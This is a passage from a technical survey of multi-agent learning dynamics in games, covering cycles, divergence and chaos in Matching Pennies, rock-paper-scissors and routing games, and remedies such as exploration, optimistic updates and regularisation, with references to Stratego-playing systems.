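On a closed loop, *a* stays bounded, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the average of *y* approaches one half. The same argument with *b* shows that the average of *x* also approaches one half.

For zero-sum games in general, the usual argument relies on regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time an agent's average regret is at most a constant divided by *t*, whatever the others do. If both agents' average regret vanishes in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies approach the set of Nash equilibria. But convergent, recurrent and even chaotic dynamics can satisfy the same regret bound, so the bound does not determine how the agents behave at any given time.

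An agent's current policy can be as exploitable as the game allows even while its average policy becomes impossible to exploit. This happens in Matching Pennies under fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s in which each agent plays the best reply to the other's average past behaviour. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, each agent then plays a single action with certainty in each round, so an opponent who knew the current policy could win every time. Saving only the last policy of such a run therefore keeps a fully exploitable policy and loses the average.

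Storing the average is easy if the policy is a table of probabilities. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, point out that it is not clear how to average policies represented by neural networks. A crude substitute is to average the networks' parameters. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information and found that a moving average of its parameters consistently played better than the latest version. Averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their policies, so the theorems about time averages do not explain that result.

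### Why two variables cannot produce chaos

The loops of Matching Pennies are regular, and different payoffs could not make them chaotic, because the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos in smooth flows in a plane.

In a smooth flow, only one trajectory passes through each point, so trajectories cannot cross themselves or each other. A trajectory in the plane that stays in a bounded region and away from fixed points eventually returns close to a point it has already visited. A short line drawn between the two points, across the direction of the flow, forms a closed curve with the stretch of trajectory between them. The trajectory cannot cross its earlier path, and the flow crosses the short line in only one direction, so the trajectory stays on one side of the curve from then on. Each later return must therefore cross the line further along in the same direction. The crossing points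 approach a limit, and the trajectory settles onto a closed loop. If the region contains fixed points, the trajectory can instead approach one of them or a chain of fixed points joined by trajectories. The argument fails in three dimensions because a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path.

Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, found that limiting how agents affect one another can enforce this regularity, as can limiting the number of variables. They considered Follow the Regularized Leader dynamics in games with any number of agents, two actions each and arbitrary payoffs. If the game is connected and each agent's payoff depends on at most one other agent, the same list of outcomes applies, and chaos is impossible. The restriction is hard to relax, since chaos can occur in two-action games with denser connections, as one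 of their examples shows, and in games with two agents and three actions.

The theorem does not apply to every version of Matching Pennies. If the game has two situations instead of one, each agent has two probabilities to learn. The state then has four variables, enough for chaos, which Geng and colleagues found in this version. The theorem also requires continuous time, so it does not cover algorithms that update in discrete steps.

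### Finite steps and noise push the agents outwards

Near even odds, suppose that both agents update at the same moment with steps of size *h*: *u* becomes *u* + *hv*, and *v* becomes *v* − *hu*. The squared distance from equilibrium is then

$$(u+hv)^2 + (v-hu)^2 = (1+h^2)(u^2+v^2),$$

so each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + *h*²). Every step follows a straight line that touches the circle the agents are on, and it ends slightly outside that circle. At *h* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005. The agents need about 63 steps to go round once, which takes them 37 per cent further out, and the distance doubles in about 139 steps. At *h* = 0.01, doubling takes about 13,900 steps. No positive step size makes the factor equal to 1.

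If the agents update in turn, with the second responding to the first's new policy, the linear map preserves area, and for any *h* below 2 the distance from the equilibrium fluctuates but stays bounded.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this outward movement for multiplicative weights update, the standard discrete counterpart of the replicator dynamics. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{hR}$, where *h* is the step size and *R* is the action's average reward, and then rescales the probabilities. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the agents move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. This also holds when the agents use different step sizes, decreasing step sizes or different regularisers. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates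 with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for any constant step size. Researchers had expected the algorithm to be recurrent, like the equation it approximates. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) adds that, in almost all zero-sum games, the policies do not stay within a reasonable range of an interior equilibrium.

In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied gradient learning in games with two agents and two actions. They proved that, from any start, at every update after some finite point, at least one agent puts all its probability on one action. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average policies approach equilibrium while the actual ones stay away from it. Bailey and Piliouras object to the common description of such dynamics as "converging" to equilibrium.

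Noise has a similar effect even without finite steps. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) added random shocks to the payoffs in the continuous equations. The conserved quantity −½ ln *V* is convex in the log-odds, so a random push outwards raises it by more than an equal push inwards lowers it. Unbiased payoff noise therefore moves the agents outwards on average. In Matching Pennies and other harmonic games, the expected value of this quantity grows without limit. The agents' expected time to leave any region away from the boundary is finite, but their expected time to return is infinite. They keep switching at random between almost pure policies rather than settling on the boundary, because no set of fixed actions attracts them.

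The closed loops therefore describe a real algorithm well for a limited number of cycles but poorly over a long run. That number is larger when the steps are small and the payoffs are precise.

### Exploration pulls them back in

The exploration term of the Boltzmann Q-learning equation acts like friction. If time runs at a scale on which selection has speed 1, the equations near even odds become *du*/*dt* = *v* − *Tu* and *dv*/*dt* = −*u* − *Tv*. The eigenvalues are −*T* ± *i*, so any positive temperature turns the loops into an inward spiral. With steps of size *h*, the distance changes by the factor

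$$\sqrt{(1-hT)^2 + h^2}.$$

At *h* = *T* = 0.1 this is about 0.995. The inward pull of exploration outweighs the outward push of the finite step only if *h* < 2*T*/(1 + *T*²). At *T* = 0.1 the limit is just under 0.2, so with *h* = 0.25 the agents spiral outwards again. In the Q-learning equation, *h* corresponds to α/*T*, so the learning rate must be below about 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1, but only below 1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to get closer to the Nash equilibrium therefore makes the agents far more sensitive to the learning rate.

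Other algorithms with softmax choice also converge. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies large populations whose members choose actions with a softmax of their regrets. In zero-sum networks, their policies converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium.

The drawback of exploration is that it usually moves the equilibrium, although not in Matching Pennies, which is symmetric. Perolat and colleagues use an asymmetric version in which the first agent gets 10 instead of 1 if both coins show tails, and the second agent loses the same amount. At the Nash equilibrium, both agents play heads with probability 11/13, or about 0.85. At the fixed point for *T* = 1, the first agent plays heads with probability 0.68 and the second with probability 0.90.

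### Optimistic updates

Another remedy leaves the equilibrium where it is. An agent that learns optimistically replaces the current gradient *g* by twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + h\,(2g_t - g_{t-1}).$$

The expression $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ equals $g_t$ plus the latest change in the gradient, so the agent responds to the gradient expected one step later if that change continues. For agents moving in a circle, the change in the gradient points towards the centre. An ordinary step increases their distance from the centre by a fraction of about *h*²/2, and the correction reduces it by about *h*². At *h* = 0.1, the exact factor multiplying the distance at each step is 0.995, so the distance halves in about 137 steps, almost as many as ordinary steps need to double it. In Matching Pennies, the distance shrinks for any *h* below about 0.58.

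Fiegel and colleagues trace the method to work by Popov in 1980. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, recount earlier proofs that optimistic gradient learning converges when the variables are unconstrained. They prove convergence for an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which keeps probabilities summing to 1. "Last iterate" means the current policy, as opposed to the average.

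With exact payoffs, the last iterate's error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, but the factor depends on the game. According to Fiegel and colleagues, Cai and others proved in 2024 that some algorithms, including this one, cannot guarantee even a rate of 1/*t* across all games. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best attainable rate is still not fully understood, even for the simplest zero-sum games.

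Convergence is much slower when an agent sees only the reward of the action it took and not what the other agent did. Fiegel and colleagues proved this with a family of two-action games in which the second agent's only equilibrium policy is to play each action with probability 1/2, while the first agent's equilibrium policy depends on a small unknown number ε. If the second agent plays its equilibrium policy, the first agent's two actions have the same expected reward, and its rewards contain no information about ε. If the second agent's probabilities differ from 1/2 by δ, the effect of ε on the first agent's expected rewards is of order δε, and the information gained per round is of order (δε)².

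If δ can stay large, the first agent can detect an ε of about $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. If the second agent's policy must converge too, δ has to become as small as the permitted error, and the smallest detectable ε is about $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one. Two algorithms in the paper reach the slower rate up to logarithmic factors, so the bound cannot be improved much. The bound depends on the restriction on what the agents see, because agents that could observe each other's actions could estimate the payoff table and recover the faster rate.

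### A moving reference policy

Exploration pulls each agent towards choosing at random. Perolat and colleagues replaced that fixed target with a reference policy μ that can change. They subtract η ln(*x*/μ) from an action's reward, where *x* is the action's current probability, and add the matching term for the opponent, which keeps the game zero-sum. With a fixed reference, the agents converge exponentially in continuous time, but to an equilibrium shifted from that of the original game. That equilibrium becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Each round brings the reference closer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

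*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method on Matching Pennies with η = 0.2 and a deliberately bad reference in which both agents play heads 99.9 per cent of the time. In the first round, learning settles where the first agent plays heads with probability 0.896 and the second with 0.263. Solving the same equations again with this point as the new reference gives about 0.47 and 0.39, and a third round gives 0.48 and 0.50.

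Near even odds, each change of reference multiplies the remaining distance by η/√(1 + η²), which is about 0.2 for η = 0.2 and 0.7 for η = 1. A weak penalty therefore needs fewer rounds, but each round takes longer because the agents approach their temporary target at a rate proportional to η. A weak penalty also provides less damping to offset the effect of finite steps. In the 2020 experiments on Leduc poker, a small card game, a weak penalty sometimes led to divergence, while moving the reference allowed convergence even with a very strong penalty. The proof covers only games in which every equilibrium is interior, but Perolat and colleagues conjectured that the result holds more widely.

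The 2022 system, DeepNash, combined the method with a deep neural network to play Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces. It learned entirely by playing against itself and used no search. On the online platform Gravon, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert humans and ranked third of all time. Because the policy's softmax form gives every action some probability, DeepNash occasionally blundered. The developers removed these blunders by setting very small probabilities to zero. The results show that the method can produce strong play at this scale, but not how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because measuring that would require computing a best reply to it, which is intractable in Stratego.

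### Matching the step to the regularisation

Later work has mostly favoured a simpler update called magnetic mirror descent. In the form that *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) uses, it is

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\left(x_i\, e^{hR_i}\right)^{1/(1+hT)},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in batch Q-learning, the exponent flattens the policy, and the fixed point is a quantal response equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the distance from even odds changes by the factor √(1 + *h*²)/(1 + *hT*), which for weak regularisation is below 1 only if *h* is less than about 2*T*. When *T* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the largest safe step falls from about 0.2 to about 0.02.

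*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego system whose training relies on this kind of coordination. Training begins with strong regularisation and large updates and ends with weak regularisation and small ones. Sokota and colleagues argue that keeping the two in proportion damps cyclical or chaotic learning, and that reducing both over time allows fast early progress without distorting the final policy. After training that cost a few thousand dollars, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Unlike DeepNash, it also searches during play, so its success cannot be attributed to the schedule alone.

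According to *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), a moving reference provably leads to a Nash equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference has guarantees only for a quantal response equilibrium, so an opponent could always exploit the result to some extent. The paper's own system uses the moving reference, partly because it reportedly needs less tuning.

Many practitioners may not need a specialised method. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs on five large games. For each game they could compute exploitability exactly, meaning how much a best-replying opponent could gain. Methods based on fictitious play, regret minimisation and growing sets of best replies did not outperform generic policy gradient methods such as PPO, a widely used algorithm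 that limits how far each update can move the policy. Straka and colleagues also used plain policy-gradient self-play for their strategy game, and their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those wins are evidence of playing strength, but exploitability is a more direct test of whether the cycles have died down.

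## Chaos and sensitivity to initial conditions

Two learners with two actions each cannot be chaotic in continuous time, because their state moves in a plane. This restriction doesn't apply to slightly larger games, whose states have more than two variables. An agent with *M* actions in each of *K* situations has *K*(*M* − 1) probabilities to learn, since the last probability in each situation follows from the others. The state of *N* such agents therefore has *NK*(*M* − 1) variables. Matching Pennies has two variables, and giving both agents a third action or adding a second situation raises the number to four.

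A smooth flow needs at least three variables to be chaotic. For replicator learning in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the minimum is four, because a conserved quantity keeps each trajectory on a surface with one dimension fewer than the state space.

### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal ties

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, changed only the rewards for a tie in rock-paper-scissors. The first agent receives ε and the second receives −ε, where ε is between −1 and 1.

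| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | ε, −ε | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | ε, −ε | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | ε, −ε |

In one example, two broadcasters compete for the same time slot, and the audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the broadcaster that makes better programmes gains a small amount, ε. Whatever the value of ε, the only Nash equilibrium is for both broadcasters to show each kind of programme a third of the time, which earns the one with better programmes ε/3 on average.

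Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ be the two agents' probabilities, and let *r* be the first agent's average reward at a given moment. Under the replicator dynamics, the relative growth rates of the first agent's three probabilities add up to ε − 3*r*. Those of the second add up to −ε + 3*r*. Hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(x_1x_2x_3\,y_1y_2y_3) = (\varepsilon - 3r) + (-\varepsilon + 3r) = 0.$$

The product of the six probabilities never changes. It equals 1/729 at the equilibrium and zero wherever an agent has given up an action, so agents that start with a product between these values never reach the equilibrium or give up an action. By the same averaging argument as for Matching Pennies, *r* averages ε/3 over a long run, so even on a chaotic orbit the agents earn on average what they would have earned at the equilibrium.

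### Reading a Poincaré section

Researchers can't draw a four-dimensional trajectory, so they use a Poincaré section. They choose a surface that the trajectory crosses repeatedly and mark a dot each time it crosses in one direction. For ε = 0, Sato and colleagues mark a dot in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* whenever the first agent is as likely to play rock as scissors while the second is less likely to play rock than scissors.

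The pattern of dots shows the type of motion. A periodic orbit keeps returning to the same few dots. A quasi-periodic trajectory combines two rhythms with unrelated periods, so it never repeats exactly. It winds around a torus, a ring-shaped surface, and its dots trace out a closed curve. Nearby quasi-periodic trajectories do not separate exponentially. A chaotic trajectory scatters its dots over an area.

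With ε = 0, the simulations produced only closed curves. As ε rose to 0.5, some curves broke up into scattered dots while others survived. In the 2002 plots, the starting points have different values of the conserved product, so neighbouring dots can belong to different surfaces. The later paper's plots, with the product held fixed, show the same mixture of curves and scatter. There is a regular orbit arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so the payoffs alone do not determine whether two agents will learn chaotically.

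Sato and colleagues confirmed this with Lyapunov exponents. The first agent started with a probability of 0.5 for rock and a small probability for paper, and the second always started with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for rock, paper and scissors. The table gives the largest exponent.

| First agent's starting probability of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0490 | 0.0616 |
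| 0.02 | 0.0014 | 0.0353 | 0.0350 |
| 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0281 |
| 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0121 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

For regular motion the exact exponent is zero, so the first column indicates the numerical error, and values above 0.01 are well above that error. At ε = 0.25, moving the start from 0.03 to 0.04 changes the motion from chaotic to regular. At the fastest rate of separation in that column, a small difference doubles about every 14 units of time, slightly longer than the 11 units that a small cycle near the equilibrium takes. The four exponents of each trajectory add up to zero because this flow conserves volume when the state is written in log-odds, so any stretching in one direction is matched by equal shrinking in another.

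With more agents, chaos does not require unequal ties. In Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, three agents in a triangle play ordinary rock-paper-scissors with each other, giving a system with six variables. Orbits that start near the equilibrium are quasi-periodic, but those that start further away have a positive largest Lyapunov exponent. The paper compares this with a double pendulum, which swings regularly near its resting position but chaotically when released from far above it.

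The product is no longer conserved if the game is not zero-sum. When a tie is worth −0.1 to one agent and 0.05 to the other, the agents drift outwards and switch between almost pure rock, paper and scissors, staying with each action longer than the last. When a tie is worth 0.1 and −0.05, they do the same but at irregular intervals. A tie is then attractive enough to one agent to break the fixed order of the cycle, which produces a chaotic transient that never ends.

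### Does chaos protect learners from exploitation?

Sato and colleagues argue that chaos could explain why intelligent agents fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. If one agent learns in a regular pattern, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit it, so the pattern should not last. If the learning is chaotic, even an intelligent opponent will struggle to extrapolate it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos.

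The weak point of the argument is that exploitation needs only a short forecast. Even at the largest exponent in the table, an error takes about 37 units of time to grow tenfold, long enough for several small cycles. An opponent may also be able to work out the learning rule. In *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023) recovered the equations of chaotic replicator learning in a perturbed rock-paper-scissors game almost perfectly. Their method typically needs five samples from a short stretch of one trajectory, though it also requires the payoffs and some general assumptions about how the agents learn.

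*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) points out that, unlike in its own model of chaotic learning with fixed steps, agents in this kind of chaos keep returning close to their starting policies and lose nothing on average. Their rewards still fluctuate more than at the equilibrium, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to prefer the equilibrium.

### Fading memory and chaotic attractors

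Sato and Crutchfield applied their equations with fading memory to the same game. If the two agents' memories fade at rates $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the equation for the rate of change of each log-ratio *z* of an agent's action probabilities gains a term −δ*z*, where δ is that agent's rate. An agent with three actions has two independent log-ratios, so a region of starting points shrinks in volume at the rate $2(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$. Such a system is called dissipative, and it can have attractors in the interior.

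*Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* follows one case in detail, in which ties are worth 0.5 to the first agent and −0.3 to the second, and the second agent's memory fades at a rate of 0.01. If the first agent's memory fades at a rate above about 0.055, the equilibrium is stable. At 0.025 and 0.021, the agents follow a limit cycle. As the rate falls further, the period of the cycle doubles repeatedly, and at 0.0198 Sato and colleagues found a chaotic attractor. At 0.01, the agents took about 100 million units of time to settle into their long-run behaviour, so a shorter simulation could easily have been misleading.

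A system can be chaotic even if its dynamics shrink volume. Suppose each update stretches a small region by 5 per cent in one direction and squeezes it by 10 per cent in another. The region's area falls by 5.5 per cent, but two points that differ in the first direction still move apart. If the motion is bounded, the region must also fold back on itself, and repeated stretching and folding produces a chaotic attractor.

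The same paper gives an example with three agents whose memories all fade at a rate of 0.01, so volume must shrink at a rate of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. The six exponents add up to −0.06, as required, but the two largest are positive, at 0.045 and 0.006. The system is chaotic even though volume shrinks, because chaos depends only on the largest exponent.

### Matching Pennies with two situations

A second situation can produce chaos. The clearest example is in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the actor-critic paper that was the source of the equation with a fast critic and a slow actor. The revision replaces the actor's update with one that does lead to that equation.

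In situation A, the first agent gets 1 if the coins match and the second gets 1 if they differ. Situation B reverses the roles. The environment switches situations whenever the first agent plays heads and otherwise stays where it is.

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the first agent's probabilities of heads, $y_A$ and $y_B$ the second agent's, and Δ the extra value to the first agent of being in A instead of B. Without exploration, the log-odds of heads change at these rates, with time scaled to remove the learning rate.

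| | In situation A | In situation B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | $(2y_A - 1) - \gamma\Delta$ | $(1 - 2y_B) + \gamma\Delta$ |
| Second agent | $1 - 2x_A$ | $2x_B - 1$ |

Solving for the value of each situation gives

$$\Delta = \frac{(2x_A-1)(2y_A-1) + (2x_B-1)(2y_B-1)}{2\,[\,1-\gamma(1-x_A-x_B)\,]}.$$

The second agent cannot influence which situation comes next, so the future affects only the first agent's rates. With γ = 0, the equations split into two separate games of Matching Pennies. A positive γ couples them through Δ, because what happens in B affects how attractive heads is in A. At γ = 0.5, the term γΔ never exceeds 1, which is also the largest possible immediate advantage. At γ = 0.95, γΔ can reach 19 when the first agent almost always plays tails and the environment rarely switches.

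The behaviour depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, Geng and colleagues found a closed loop in each situation. At γ = 0.5, the path was more intricate but still regular, winding around a torus. At γ = 0.95, it was chaotic. The largest Lyapunov exponent stayed close to zero over much of the range of discount factors and became positive only at the high end. To test sensitivity to initial conditions, they added 0.001 to each of the four starting probabilities in one run and subtracted 0.001 in another, and both trajectories diverged from the original.

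These dynamics are slow. In the simulations with actual agents, the actor's learning rate was one ten-millionth, so one unit of time in the equations corresponds to ten million interactions.

### How exploration contracts volume

With γ = 0, the equations without exploration conserve volume in log-odds because no agent's rate of change depends on its own policy, as in ordinary Matching Pennies. With γ above zero, the first agent's rate of change does depend on its own policy, because that policy affects Δ. Volume can then grow in some places and shrink in others. Geng and colleagues proved that a weighted volume is still conserved, for any number of agents, situations and actions. The weight at each joint policy is the determinant of *I* − γ*P*, where *P* is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one situation to another and *I* is the identity matrix.

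The weight always lies between $(1-\gamma)^K$ and $(1+\gamma)^K$, or between 0.0025 and about 3.8 for two situations and γ = 0.95. The ordinary volume of a region can therefore vary by a factor of up to about 1,500, but it cannot shrink towards zero. So without exploration, no interior equilibrium can attract the agents, just as in ordinary Matching Pennies, where area is conserved. Attractors on the boundary remain possible because the boundary is infinitely far away in log-odds.

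An entropy bonus of strength η changes the equation for the log-ratios *z* of action probabilities to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D(z) - \eta z,$$

where *D*(*z*) contains the differences in value between actions. The rate at which volume expands at a point is the sum, over all variables, of the derivative of each variable's speed with respect to that variable. The new term contributes −η for each of the *NK*(*M* − 1) variables, so exploration lowers the rate by *NK*(*M* − 1)η. If time counts policy updates, this becomes *NK*(*M* − 1)αβη, where α is the actor's learning rate and β = 1/*T* is the inverse of the softmax temperature in the earlier actor-critic equation. The revised paper combines α and β into a single rate.

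For the two-situation game with η = 0.1, the reduction is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. With γ = 0, a region keeps about 67 per cent of its volume after each unit of time. With a positive γ, future values also affect the contraction, so the total at a given point may be larger or smaller.

Contraction alone does not rule out chaos, so other evidence is needed to show convergence. Geng and colleagues proved that an interior equilibrium is stable exactly when η exceeds the largest real part of the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of *D* at that point. When both agents play heads half the time in both situations, those eigenvalues are ±*i*/2, whatever the discount factor, because Δ changes only to second order there. Their real parts are zero, so any positive η makes even play stable against small disturbances. But this result is local, and the chaotic run at γ = 0.95 began far from even play, with the first agent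 choosing heads 92 per cent of the time in B.

For starting points further away, the evidence is numerical. At η = 0.1, the largest exponent was negative across the whole range of discount factors. At γ = 0.95, ten trajectories from randomly sampled policies all converged to even play through shrinking oscillations. A chaotic attractor is therefore unlikely to survive at this strength of exploration, though ten starting points in four dimensions cannot rule out a small one. The results also do not show how weak exploration can be before chaos returns.

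### Volume expansion in discrete updates

Algorithms that update in steps can expand volume even where the corresponding flow conserves it. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) uses this expansion to prove a form of chaos for multiplicative weights update in zero-sum games. It describes the state by cumulative payoffs, the total reward that each action would have earned so far.

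In Matching Pennies, the log-odds *a* and *b* of heads can stand in for these totals. With steps of size *h*, *a* becomes *a* + 2*h*(2*y* − 1) and *b* becomes *b* − 2*h*(2*x* − 1), where *x* and *y* are the probabilities of heads. The determinant of the Jacobian is the factor by which an update changes the area of a small patch of starting points:

$$1 + 16h^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y).$$

This exceeds 1 whenever both agents use both actions. When each agent is equally likely to use either action, it equals 1 + *h*², so with *h* = 0.1 the area grows by 1 per cent per update. As its area grows, the patch must become wider, because no shape has a larger area than a disc of the same diameter.

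The general proof has the same structure. Volume grows exponentially, so diameter does too, which Cheung and Piliouras call Lyapunov chaos. A tiny difference doubles in a time at most of order 1/*h*². The result also holds for other regularisers, for agents that use different algorithms or slowly decreasing step sizes, and for large networks of agents in zero-sum games.

This notion of chaos is weaker than the usual one, which also requires the motion to stay bounded. Near even odds, for example, all small differences grow exponentially, but the agents follow the regular outward spiral described in the previous section. A larger diameter shows only that some pair of starting points has moved apart, and the pair may differ in cumulative payoffs but behave almost the same. An agent with log-odds of 10 and one with log-odds of 20, for instance, both play heads more than 99.99 per cent of the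 time.

The exponential growth cannot continue forever. Each total changes by a bounded amount per round, so the diameter of a patch can grow at most linearly over a long run. This limit is compatible with the exponential growth because the expansion factor approaches 1 as the agents approach pure policies.

The theorem establishes that small errors in the agents' cumulative payoffs grow quickly while the agents are still mixing their actions. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* notes that this growth explains why simulations of the algorithm are so sensitive to rounding. The theorem is consistent with the convergence of time averages, and it does not show that the policies settle on a chaotic attractor. Bounded chaos in discrete updates needs another mechanism, such as the large steps that can make even a single variable chaotic.

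Whether the patch grows or shrinks depends on the game. If both agents want the coins to match, the second agent's update changes sign and the factor becomes 1 − 16*h*²*x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*), so small steps shrink the patch. Optimistic updates reverse both results. They contract volume in zero-sum games and expand it in coordination games, where the agents' interests coincide, so an optimistic algorithm that stabilises competing agents can make cooperating ones more sensitive to where they started. Many games combine the two kinds of incentive. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) extends the analysis to these games using a single function of the cumulative payoffs, whose sign determines whether volume grows or shrinks at each point.

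## How learning rates and population size produce chaos

Large steps can make learning chaotic even when the state has only one variable. The best-studied example is a congestion game, in which a resource costs each agent more as more agents use it. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version in which a large population of drivers chooses between two routes every day.

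### The two-route map

Let *N* be the total demand and *x* the share of drivers on route one. A trip on route one costs (1 − *b*)*Nx*, and a trip on route two costs *bN*(1 − *x*), where *b* lies between 0 and 1. The difference is *N*(*x* − *b*), so the routes cost the same when *x* = *b*, which is the Nash equilibrium. That split also gives the lowest total cost, so any extra cost comes from how the drivers learn.

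All drivers start with the same policy and choose route one with probability *x*. After each round, they apply multiplicative weights update with learning rate ε: they multiply the probability of each route by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost, then rescale. Dividing through by the factor for route one gives

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}, \qquad a = N \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

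Demand and learning rate enter only through *a*, so doubling the number of drivers has the same effect as doubling ln(1/(1 − ε)). In terms of the log-odds *u* of choosing route one, the update is simply

$$u_{n+1} = u_n - a(x_n - b).$$

The equilibrium loses stability when the slope of the map there, 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*), reaches −1, which happens at *a* = 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)). For two identical routes, *b* = 0.5 and the critical value of *a* is 8. With ε = 0.01, *a* reaches 8 at a demand of about 796, and with ε = 0.001 at about 7,996. At this critical value, a 60–40 split between the routes is followed by a 40–60 split the next day. If drivers respond any more strongly, a small imbalance becomes a larger one on the other side.

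### The cost of oscillation

With *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 10, if 55 per cent of drivers start on route one, its share over the next three days is about 43, 61 and 34 per cent. The swings grow until the share alternates between 14.5 and 85.5 per cent. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for two identical routes and any *a* above 8, a two-day cycle like this attracts every starting split that uses both routes, except for a countable set from which the drivers land exactly on the unstable equilibrium.

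The average share on route one is still 0.5. For every *b* and *a*, the long-run average equals *b*, even when the drivers never settle. As in Matching Pennies, the log-odds stay bounded, so the differences *x* − *b* that change them must average to zero. Each route therefore has the same average cost as at equilibrium, 0.25*N* in this example.

The drivers nevertheless pay more than that. Every day, 85.5 per cent of them are on the crowded route, which costs about 0.43*N*, while the rest pay about 0.07*N*. The average driver pays 0.376*N*, about 1.5 times the optimum. In general, the ratio of average cost to optimal cost is

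$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)},$$

where Var(*x*) is the long-run variance of the share on route one. The cost rises quickly beyond the critical value: at *a* = 9 it is already 30 per cent above the optimum. For identical routes it approaches twice the optimum as *a* grows, because almost everyone ends up on the same route each day.

A driver who stayed on one route would have an average travel time of 0.25*N*, which is lower than every learner's, so the learners' regret does not vanish. This happens even though the average split between routes is at equilibrium. In the zero-sum games discussed earlier, time averages at equilibrium went with vanishing regret.

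### From period doubling to period three

If the routes differ, further increases in *a* produce more complicated behaviour. For *b* = 0.7, the equilibrium loses stability at *a* ≈ 9.5. At *a* = 12, the share alternates between about 0.46 and 0.94. This two-cycle loses stability at *a* ≈ 12.9, and the drivers then repeat their pattern every four rounds. Cycles of 8, 16 and more rounds follow after ever smaller increases in *a*, until chaos begins.

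Chotibut and colleagues followed such a sequence numerically by holding *a* fixed and varying *b*. The ratio between successive intervals approached 4.669, the Feigenbaum constant, which also appears in period doubling in many other systems. Beyond the end of the sequence, parameter ranges that produce chaos alternate with ranges in which a stable cycle returns.

The log-odds equation shows why unequal routes matter. An update lowers the log-odds by about *a*(1 − *b*) when almost everyone is on route one, and raises them by about *ab* when almost everyone is on route two. For *b* = 0.5 these steps are equal, and the population jumps back and forth. For *b* = 1/3 the fall is twice as large as the rise, so the share on route one takes two rounds to recover. At *a* = 21, this share cycles through 0.047, 0.953 and 0.00005. Its average over the cycle must equal *b*, and it is one third.

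Cycles of three rounds exist for every *b* other than 0.5 once *a* is large enough. For *b* below 0.5, the proof starts from a share *x*₀ below *b* for which nearly everyone chooses route one in the next round. The overcrowding drives almost everyone off the route in the second round, and in the third round the share is still below *x*₀. If a continuous map of an interval moves a point above its starting value after one step and below it after three, the map must have a cycle of period three.

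### Li-Yorke chaos

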